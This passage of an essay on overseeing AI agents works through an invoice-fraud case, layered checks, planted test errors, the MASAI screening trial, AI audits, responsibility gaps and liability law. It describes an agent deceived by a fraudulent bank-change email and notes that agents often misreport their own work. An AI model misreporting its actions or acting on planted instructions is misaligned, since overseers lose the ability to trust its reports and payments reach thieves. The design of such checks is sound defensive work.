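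The checker also needs a record of how the work was done. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% published their code, but only 38% published the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Checkers face the same problem when an accounts agent doesn't record which document an account number came from.

Fixed programs should handle any check that can be computed from the data. They can find an account number that differs from the one on file, an invoice number that the company has already paid, a sum above the order, or two instalments that together exceed a limit. A persuasive email has no effect on them, so the errors they miss should have little connection to the errors a model misses. They should use last night's copy of the supplier record, which the agent cannot change, so that its edits don't affect the checks.

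Programs cannot check anything that is not in the data, such as whether the supplier really has changed banks. A faulty rule fails in the same way on every payment, so a thief who discovers the fault can use it repeatedly. Running a comparison costs almost nothing, but somebody has to keep the rules up to date and deal with false alarms.

### Tiers, audits and planted errors

The remaining cases need judgment, which a company can ration by checking in tiers. Every case gets a quick check, and doubtful ones go on to a more thorough check. This catches frauds that look unusual but misses those that look ordinary, because they never reach the second check.

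Suppose the first check escalates 90% of frauds, along with 25 of the day's 500 invoices. If the clerk catches 80% of the frauds that reach her, the two checks together catch 72%, compared with 80% if she could review all 500 invoices with the same attention. To match that 80%, she would have to catch 89% of the frauds that reach her. That seems plausible if she has 25 invoices a day and time to phone about each one, whereas few people would keep catching 80% while reviewing 500.

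The agent must have no say in what gets escalated. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory approval and interruption as constraints that an agent cannot bypass, and the escalation rule should be one too. The clerk should also reach her own view before she reads why the lower tier escalated the case, so that she doesn't inherit that tier's context.

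Random audits can catch errors that the tiers miss. Each day a person picks five of the 500 payments at random, whether or not anything flagged them, and repeats the whole check from the original documents. At 15 minutes each, this takes 75 minutes.

Audits of this size are almost useless for catching rare frauds. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent and no other check stopped it, the auditor would find one about every 200 working days. Audits are much better at finding common faults, such as payments with no matching order. After 300 audits without a fault, which takes 60 working days, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments have one. If it is worried about skipped phone calls, it should also sample payments that followed a change of bank details, since a general sample will contain very few of them.

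Planted errors test the checkers. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. In an accounts department, someone outside the team creates a fake invoice or a fake notice of new bank details, and the payment software blocks the payment even if everybody approves it. The tests will soon expose a clerk who approves everything in her queue without checking it. They cannot reveal weaknesses to a kind of fraud that nobody thought of planting, and unconvincing fakes will make the checkers look better than they are. Good fakes also take time to prepare, and employers lose some goodwill from the people they test.

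Planted errors can also be used to measure the correlation between checkers' mistakes, which can't be done by testing one checker alone. If a model and a clerk see the same 100 planted frauds, each misses 20 and both miss the same 12, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A clerk who receives one planted fraud each working day would need about five months to check all 100. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim similarly recommend testing panels of models on a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

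### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on tiers comes from medicine. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or the usual two readers.

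*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. But they could see the risk score from the start, so their context was only partly separate from the AI's. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously false. They could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

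*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These are the closest thing in screening to a checker's misses, although some are new tumours that no reader could have seen.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
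|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and the cancer detection rate rose by 29% with no significant rise in false positives. Interval cancers were 12% lower, but that difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as an achieved reduction, which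 the data don't establish.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. Most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years, and they account for part of the rise in sensitivity. Many were small invasive tumours, which may be better found early, but some may never have caused harm. Similarly, a stricter payment checker could find many more irregularities without reducing a company's losses much.

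Triage predictably gives less human review to cancers that the AI scores too low. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader. The trial's results suggest that gains elsewhere at least made up for this.

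*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more independent design, used in an earlier study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This prevents the AI from influencing the readers, but the programme still pays for two readings of every image.

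Several features of MASAI do not carry over to agents. Its AI checked images of patients, so there was no second AI whose mistakes it might share. Tumours cannot adapt to the rule that decides which scans get a single reading, but a thief who discovers that invoices below 5,000 euros get less attention will send invoices for 4,900. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually revealed most of the errors in MASAI, but many of an agent's errors are never found. The task was also narrow and repetitive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes it as a perceptual task and treats open-ended diagnosis separately.

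The radiologists also had experience that a clerk who approves an agent's actions between other duties lacks. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so the results may not hold even for other screening programmes.

MASAI's method applies to other fields better than its numbers do. The trial compared women's outcomes under two complete screening arrangements, which an accuracy test of the AI alone could not have done. A company could likewise assign suppliers at random to two ways of checking payments, then compare losses, delays and hours of work after a year.

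### A complete arrangement for the invoice

The accounts department could combine these designs as follows:

1. The finance director and the head of internal audit write the success condition. The agent and the accounts manager cannot change it.
2. The agent may read invoices and propose payments. It may not edit supplier records or release money.
3. A fixed program compares each proposal with the order, the delivery note, earlier payments and last night's copy of the supplier record. It holds any payment that does not match.
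4. A second model from another company reads the original invoice and emails in a new session, without the agent's summary. It may hold a payment but cannot release one that the program has held.
5. A clerk handles every held payment. If the bank details have changed, she rings the number that was on file before the email arrived, and records the answer before she sees what the agent or the second model concluded.
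6. After the payment, a program compares the bank's receipt with the success condition, and the supplier gets a notice at its old address.
7. An auditor who reports to the head of internal audit repeats the check on five random payments a day, and plants a false change of bank details every week or so.

With the 40,000 euro invoice, the agent may accept the thief's email as genuine and propose the payment. The second model may accept it too, because models often make the same mistakes. The program and the clerk don't rely on either model's judgment of the email. The program holds the payment because the new account number differs from last night's copy. The clerk rings the old phone number, and the supplier tells her that it never changed banks.

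Suppose that each day four suppliers change banks, and the program and the second model together hold eight other payments. At ten minutes each, these 12 cases take the clerk two hours. The audits add an hour and a quarter, for a total of three and a quarter hours, compared with 25 hours to review every action.

The arrangement still has gaps. A thief who controls the supplier's telephone line, or has an accomplice at the supplier, can confirm the false account. A fraudulent new supplier has no old number on file, so the company should take the first number from a signed contract or an official register, never from the invoice. The check also loses its separate appointment if the accounts manager can order the clerk to skip the calls on busy days, when a thief would most want them skipped.

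### Auditing a whole company

An outside auditor examines whether a company's controls work, and seldom looks at a single action. The largest American AI developers promised such audits in an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers that the companies should have: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that tests whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

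In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

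On these dates, the auditors could start a month before the minimum standards are in place, so at first they may have no fixed condition to test the companies against. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and US law reduces it by making a board committee, rather than managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. The AI companies could give that job to the committees they have promised.

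Even a well-chosen auditor is limited by the evidence she can get. She may find faults that the internal team missed if she can read the logs, run her own tests on the models and plant errors. But if the company gives her only its own reports, she is in much the same position as the manager who saw the word "verified" and approved the payment.

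## Who answers for a decision that was checked

Any set of checks will let some frauds through. Suppose the accounts agent proposes the 40,000 euro payment, a second model passes it, a clerk approves it, and the money goes to the thief. The supplier still wants its money, and the finance director wants an explanation. The clerk and the companies that sold the models can blame each other.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

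Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. The clerk's forum might be the finance director, and the company's might be a court.

Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor only supplies information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. But a company that publishes its agents' logs is accountable for the agents only if a specific body examines the logs, can ask questions and can attach consequences to the answers.

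People also use "responsible" to mean causing a harm, being to blame for it or being liable to pay for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not to blame for them, though she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. An inquiry would still expect her to explain what happened, and her employer might have to compensate the families.

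An AI agent can cause a loss but can't be liable for it, because it has no property and no legal personality. Whether it can be to blame is more disputed. The handbook chapter argues that blame makes sense only if other people's reactions can affect the one blamed, mentally or physically. It argues that today's systems can't be affected in this way, but doesn't rule out that later ones will be.

The agent comes closer to being accountable because it can answer the director's questions at any length, though agents often misreport their own work. Consequences are the bigger problem. Bovens notes that many actors change their conduct in advance because they expect to be judged. A clerk who may face questions next month has a reason to ring the supplier today, but an agent has no job to lose and may not remember the payment.

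Courts hold companies responsible even though companies don't have feelings either, but a company has money to lose and managers who care about losing it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) mentions a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems in a similar way, as group agents. If the accounts agent were treated like a company, the supplier could sue it, but it could not pay.

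*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide with the argument that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The conclusion follows only if nobody else can answer for what the computer decides.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can. The argument in Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

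1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator is responsible while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it works. The manufacturer then can't predict what it will do in a given situation, and no manual can tell the operator.
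4. Often the operator can't supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has better information than she does, or works where no expert is available.
5. So there are harms over which nobody had enough control to be fairly responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

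The argument applies even to an accounts agent that doesn't learn on the job. Its behaviour still depends on emails its developer has never seen, including the thief's, so the developer could not have predicted this payment.

The fourth premise is much weaker for the invoice. Matthias considers having an expert verify a machine's lung cancer diagnoses, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places without one. The accounts department, however, has a clerk and a telephone. If nobody could supervise the payment, it is because somebody decided how many clerks to employ and what to show them.

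### Do designers and users remain responsible?

Critics also attack the first premise. The handbook chapter describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. A company that lets an agent pay invoices is in a similar position, since fraud with false bank details is a known risk. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

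Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and for the rest the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether people keep the risk from these machines at an acceptable level.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that this kind of reply underestimates autonomy. A truly autonomous robot would make its own decisions, so its makers could point out that nothing they did caused any particular act. That may be right about such a robot, but the accounts agent is different, because the developer's training and the company's permissions both helped to cause the payment.

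In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the difficulty is too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation. Kiener holds that anyone who helps to cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did everything right. When a self-driving vehicle crashes, that could include its engineers, testers and user.

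This is a good account of who should have to explain a failure. Matthias also asks who deserves blame, and the account is less helpful on that question because Kiener's lorry driver deserves no blame.

### Is the gap any worse than usual, and does it matter?

Responsibility was hard to assign long before AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning light. The handbook chapter uses the case to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to establish who is responsible for what.

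*Find the Gap* points out that we hold each other responsible even though we often lack full knowledge and control of what we do. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) similarly treats responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology.

These replies show that imperfect control doesn't remove responsibility, but replacing people with agents leaves fewer people to answer for a decision. If three employees pass a fraudulent invoice, the director can question and discipline all three. If agents replace two of them, only one employee is left, and she may get the blame that three people would have shared.

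Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but worry less about them. According to Champagne, Peter Königs thinks these gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, because a careless or malicious person would clearly be to blame. Champagne replies that such a gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. That settles little, because a company still needs to know how serious the problem is and what to do about it.

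Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may wrong one of them whatever she does, and letting a machine choose could spare her some of that burden. This may be a benefit in medicine, but it doesn't apply to the invoice, because deciding whether to pay a thief involves no such dilemma.

Danaher takes a more useful distinction from a European Commission report. There may be nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame or nobody to pay for it, and these gaps need different remedies. Insurance can repay the supplier even if nobody was at fault. An engineer can repair a faulty rule without anyone being punished, but only if somebody has the duty to find out what went wrong.

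### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that people find someone to blame too easily. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

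A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles per hour killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down. Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

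Vasquez had limited control over how the car was set up. Fortune (2019) reports that its automatic emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove, "to reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and that Uber relied on the driver to step in. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's software had no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to counter their complacency among the contributing factors in the crash.

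There is still a serious case for holding her responsible. Watching the road was her job, and with a brake pedal and a steering wheel she had more control than most people who oversee automated systems. According to Motor Authority, the NTSB concluded that the main cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Boredom is a better explanation for a driver's mind wandering than for her looking at a phone. Uber's mistakes made her attention more important, and she knew she was there because the system was still being tested.

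A prosecutor nevertheless found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

On this evidence Vasquez deserved some of the blame, so the case only partly fits Elish's idea. It fits because only the person in the driver's seat was convicted, and nobody who had decided on the brakes, the software or the size of the crew faced charges.

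A civil jury can divide responsibility more finely. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida was using the company's Autopilot system when he bent down to find his phone, and the car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, finding that his distraction did not excuse the way the company had designed and sold the system. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla contested the verdict.

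### Who can point to whom

Four parties have something to explain about the invoice:

| Party | What it did | Whom it can point to | What it still has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | Sold an agent that accepted a false email | The company, which let the agent change bank details | Whether it warned buyers how often this happens |
| The checking model's vendor | Sold a checker that compared the payment with the instruction | The company, which did not give the checker the email | Whether it told buyers what the checker could not catch |
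| The clerk | Approved a request marked "details verified" | The agent's summary, and the manager who set her workload | Why she did not ring the supplier, if she had the time and the number |
| The accounts manager | Chose the agent, the screen and the workload | The clerk and both vendors, who all offered some protection | Why money could go to a new account without a phone call |

The manager has the weakest excuse, because she decided what the others could see and do and could have required the call for every change of bank details. How much the clerk has to answer for depends on what her screen showed, which is not in the table. If it hid the change, she had formal authority over the payment but no real authority. If it showed the old and new numbers side by side, she has much more to answer for.

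If the model and the clerk both had to approve the payment, either could have stopped it by refusing, so each approval made a difference. If one approval was enough, the clerk can truthfully say that the payment would have gone out without hers, but Kiener would not accept this as an excuse. When two people each do enough to cause a harm, both are fully answerable, just as two assassins are if either bullet would have killed. Only a backup who never acted is excused, such as a colleague who would have approved the payment if the clerk had been away.

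On this view, each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved, though people inside an organisation may act as if it does. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* observes that when a whole network shares responsibility for a patient, her needs can become nobody's particular concern. The accounts department runs the same risk if the clerk assumes that the model has checked the bank details and the manager assumes that the clerk has.

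Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person for her own contribution. The supplier should pursue the company, since it can't be expected to find out which employee or model failed. Inside the company, judging each person's contribution is fairer but takes more work and better records. Picking a member at random would be quick but unjust to a clerk who had never handled the invoice.

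### Where the loss falls

More than one party can be to blame, but somebody has to bear the loss of the 40,000 euros. Paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt to a supplier, so the company will usually have to pay again. The supplier may bear some or all of the loss if its own carelessness let the thief in. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into one American car dealer's email account and persuaded another dealer to wire about $736,000 to the wrong bank. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer had failed to take reasonable care.

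Negligence generally means a failure to take such care. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a well-known test for it in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L.

If calling the supplier costs 10 euros of a clerk's time, skipping the call on a 40,000 euro invoice is careless whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 4,000, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost of the call. Courts do not apply this formula mechanically, and many countries don't use it, but it shows why a company would struggle to defend a process that skipped the call, however many models had checked the payment.

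Employers normally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause to outsiders at work. Whether an employer can recover its own loss from the employee depends on the country. German courts, for example, protect an employee who was only slightly negligent and generally make her bear the full loss only if she was grossly negligent or caused it on purpose. Approving a request marked "verified" would rarely count as gross negligence.

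One company has argued that it need not answer for what its software tells people, because an AI agent isn't an employee. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, although the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

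In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

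The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has authorised to move money. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the fault with others. The law therefore prevents companies from using Matthias's gap as a complete defence.

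A company can also try to recover its loss from the vendor, but the contract will often limit what the vendor has to pay. Product law won't help with the invoice. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, compensates individuals for injuries, damaged private property and lost private data. It excludes purely financial losses and claims by companies. It would be far more useful to a patient injured by a defective medical agent, because it covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of fault (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*).

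When an organization delegates work to software, the software's maker can sometimes be sued too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged discrimination by software that employers used to screen applications, and sued its maker. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, since they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

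### Named owners with enough power

One remedy is to name an owner for each process before anything goes wrong. Britain does this for banks, whose senior managers must each have a written statement of their responsibilities. After TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that ran the move. He had not ensured that the bank had enough assurance of the supplier's readiness. A manager might similarly accept an agent's word that the bank details were verified.

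An owner without enough power over a process just takes the blame when it fails. If the accounts manager owns the payment process but the technology department sets the agent's permissions, she could lose her job over a setting she couldn't change. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats such mismatches of control as a separate problem from not knowing who is responsible. She should at least be able to change the agent's permissions, hire or reassign clerks, and suspend the agent without asking anyone. If the company won't give her these powers, it should name whoever has them as the owner instead.

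The clerk's duties should match her power too. If her quota leaves her 30 seconds per request and a call takes ten minutes, whoever set the quota should answer for the calls she doesn't make.

### Records that show what the approver saw

Nobody can apply these distinctions without records. A log that contains only "approved, 14:32" proves that the clerk clicked, which suits everybody except the clerk. For each approval, the company should keep:

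- the screen exactly as it appeared, including the agent's summary
- the documents she could have opened, and those she did open
- how long she had, and how many other requests were waiting
- what would have happened if she had refused
- the versions of the agent, the checking model and the rules in force at the time.

The fourth item is the easiest to overlook. If the company's software released the last ten payments she refused, her approval of the next one means very little.

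Developers of agents have published much more about recording actions than about correcting them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, but only 6 clearly showed where someone could step in, 4 that whoever validated the result was independent, 2 how to recover from a mistake, and 1 how an affected person could challenge the action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls that they don't describe in public. Even so, the figures fit Bovens's warning about transparency, because a complete log won't help a supplier that has nobody to complain to.

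Keeping records can also intrude on privacy. Jenkins and colleagues point out that tracing an agent's errors can require storing the private information that the system is supposed to protect. Detailed logs of how a clerk works are a form of surveillance. The company can reduce both problems by restricting access to the logs and keeping full records only for approvals above a certain sum.

A company also tends to record some people more closely than others. In Tempe, a camera inside the car filmed Vasquez looking down, but none filmed the meetings in which Uber decided to use one driver instead of two. Records should therefore include who chose the agent's permissions, the approval screen and the clerk's workload, and any warnings those people received, so that an investigator's best evidence isn't about the person who had the least control.

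### Liability for the arrangement

The designer of an arrangement should pay for its failures because it can prevent them most cheaply. In the accounts department, the designer is usually the company that employs the clerk. The company can add a mandatory phone call for a few euros per changed account, while the clerk can protect herself only by working more slowly than her manager allows. A vendor should bear part of the loss if it sold the whole arrangement ready-made or hid known error rates.

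The main objection is that people who never pay for mistakes may become careless. A clerk who knew that the designer would bear every loss would have less reason to ring the supplier. But the company can prevent this without taking 40,000 euros from her, by asking her to explain each call she failed to make and disciplining her if she ignored a clear warning.

Strict liability could also discourage vendors from selling useful checks. A vendor whose checker stops 80% of frauds might withdraw it if it had to pay for the other 20%, which would leave its customers worse off. A better rule would hold the vendor to the miss rate it advertised. If it advertised 20% but the checker missed 50% of the frauds a customer planted as a test, the vendor should pay for the difference. If the advertised rate was accurate and the customer relied on the checker alone for a 40,000 euro payment, the customer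 should bear the loss.

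## Which decisions should be reserved to people

Whoever designs an arrangement also chooses which decisions to reserve to people, meaning that an agent may never take them. For example, an accounts department could reserve every change of bank details, and a state could reserve every prison sentence. People defend reserving decisions for three different reasons, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

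### Three reasons for reserving a decision

The argument from competence is that people decide better:

1. On decisions of this kind, people make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the available machine.
2. The difference is worth the extra time and cost.
3. So a person should decide.

A direct comparison can refute the argument that people should keep a decision because they judge better, provided that people and AI agents judge the same cases, the right answers are known and the people work under normal conditions. Anthropic's test with planted commands refuted it for approvals by inattentive testers, but the evidence on research proposals still favours people. Either result could change with the next model, so a rule based only on competence needs a review date.

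The argument from accountability is different:

1. Anyone who exercises power over others should have to explain their decisions and face consequences for bad ones.
2. A machine cannot face consequences.
3. If a machine decides, nobody can properly answer for the decision.
4. So a person should decide.

The third premise is the weak one. Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot, and a company can name an owner who answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. The argument therefore often supports putting a named person in charge of the machine, without requiring her to make each decision. The third premise is false in any setting where people wrongly refused by a machine get an explanation and a correction as quickly as people wrongly refused by an official. Evidence that the machine is accurate does not rebut the argument, because even a correct decision may need explaining.

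Finally, some people hold that an institution owes those affected a human judgment:

1. Some decisions condemn a person or take away something central to her life, such as her liberty or her child.
2. An institution that does this to her owes her a judgment by someone who can listen, understand what the loss means and show mercy.
3. AI systems cannot do this.
4. So a person should decide, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

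This argument holds whatever the error rates are, but following it can harm people when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose judges wrongly jail 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly jail 20. Reserving the decision to judges then sends ten more innocent people to jail, some of whom would surely have preferred the machine. A court could let each defendant choose, much as American defendants can often give up their right to a jury. But that wouldn't work in a custody dispute where only one parent wants a human judge.

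Other evidence is relevant to the premises. If hearings last two minutes, defendants are not getting the judgment the court owes them, whoever signs the sentence. Evidence that an AI system understood loss would weaken the third premise, though there is no accepted test for such understanding. The second premise is a moral claim, so surveys of what defendants want could inform it but not settle it.

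Only the argument from competence gives much reason to reserve the decision on the 40,000 euro invoice to a person. The company needs somebody to answer for the payment, but the owner of the process can do that without deciding on each invoice, and nobody is owed a hearing about an invoice.

### Machines that may grant but not refuse

Some rules reserve refusals to people, but not approvals. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an AI system "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Read literally, the statute reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to such a professional, which would include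 approvals, but the explicit ban on AI covers only denials, delays and changes. Before the AI rule, California already barred insurers' unlicensed staff from denying care on these grounds, but not from approving it.

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The software can find a routine applicant eligible by itself, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer checks whether the applicant is inadmissible, for instance on security grounds, and makes the final decision. The restriction on refusals by software is the department's own policy. Canada's immigration act lets officers use automated systems for decisions and does not limit these to favourable ones, so a government could drop the restriction without going to parliament.

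Germany's main rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgment. This applies to both approvals and refusals. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss. For insurers, however, Germany's data protection act lifts the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions when the insurer grants the customer's request.

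| Rule | What a machine may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| California, health insurers | Approve care, on the usual reading | Denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Canada, visitor visas | Find a routine applicant eligible | The admissibility check, the final decision and every refusal |
| Germany, public authorities | Grant or refuse, if a law permits it and leaves no discretion | Anything that involves discretion or judgment |
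| Germany, private insurers | Grant a request | Most refusals |

The reasoning behind grant-only rules is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may be ill or far from home, while a wrong approval mainly harms the institution that chose the machine. Applicants who are refused also want reasons and a hearing, which successful applicants seldom do. The rules still give easy cases a quick answer and leave staff more time for the rest.

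The benefit depends on what the staff do with that time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Even at that speed, every refusal would carry a physician's name. California's requirement to consider the patient's own history is meant to prevent such cursory review, but a regulator would need records of which files the doctors opened to enforce it.

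Software that can only grant requests may also hurt people by leaving them in the queue, which is why the word "delay" in California's law matters. The applicants it does not clear could face a harsher officer, too. Suppose 800 of 1,000 visa applicants qualify, and the software clears 500 of those 800. Of the 500 applicants left for the officer, 300 qualify, which is 60% instead of the original 80%. The officer would count the same doubt twice if she knew that the software had passed over an applicant because of a gap in his employment and then held the gap against him herself.

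This approach fails when a wrong approval harms a third party. A firearms licence granted to the wrong person can lead to a stranger's death, and a wrong building permit can block a neighbour's daylight. In such cases, it makes more sense to reserve approvals for people and let the machine refuse provisionally, with a quick appeal to an official. In the invoice example, a wrong approval sends the money to a thief, so the second model in the accounts department may hold a payment but not release one.

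Wrong approvals also tend to stay hidden, because applicants complain about refusals but have no reason to appeal against a licence they wanted. An institution that lets a machine grant requests should therefore have people recheck a random sample of the approvals.

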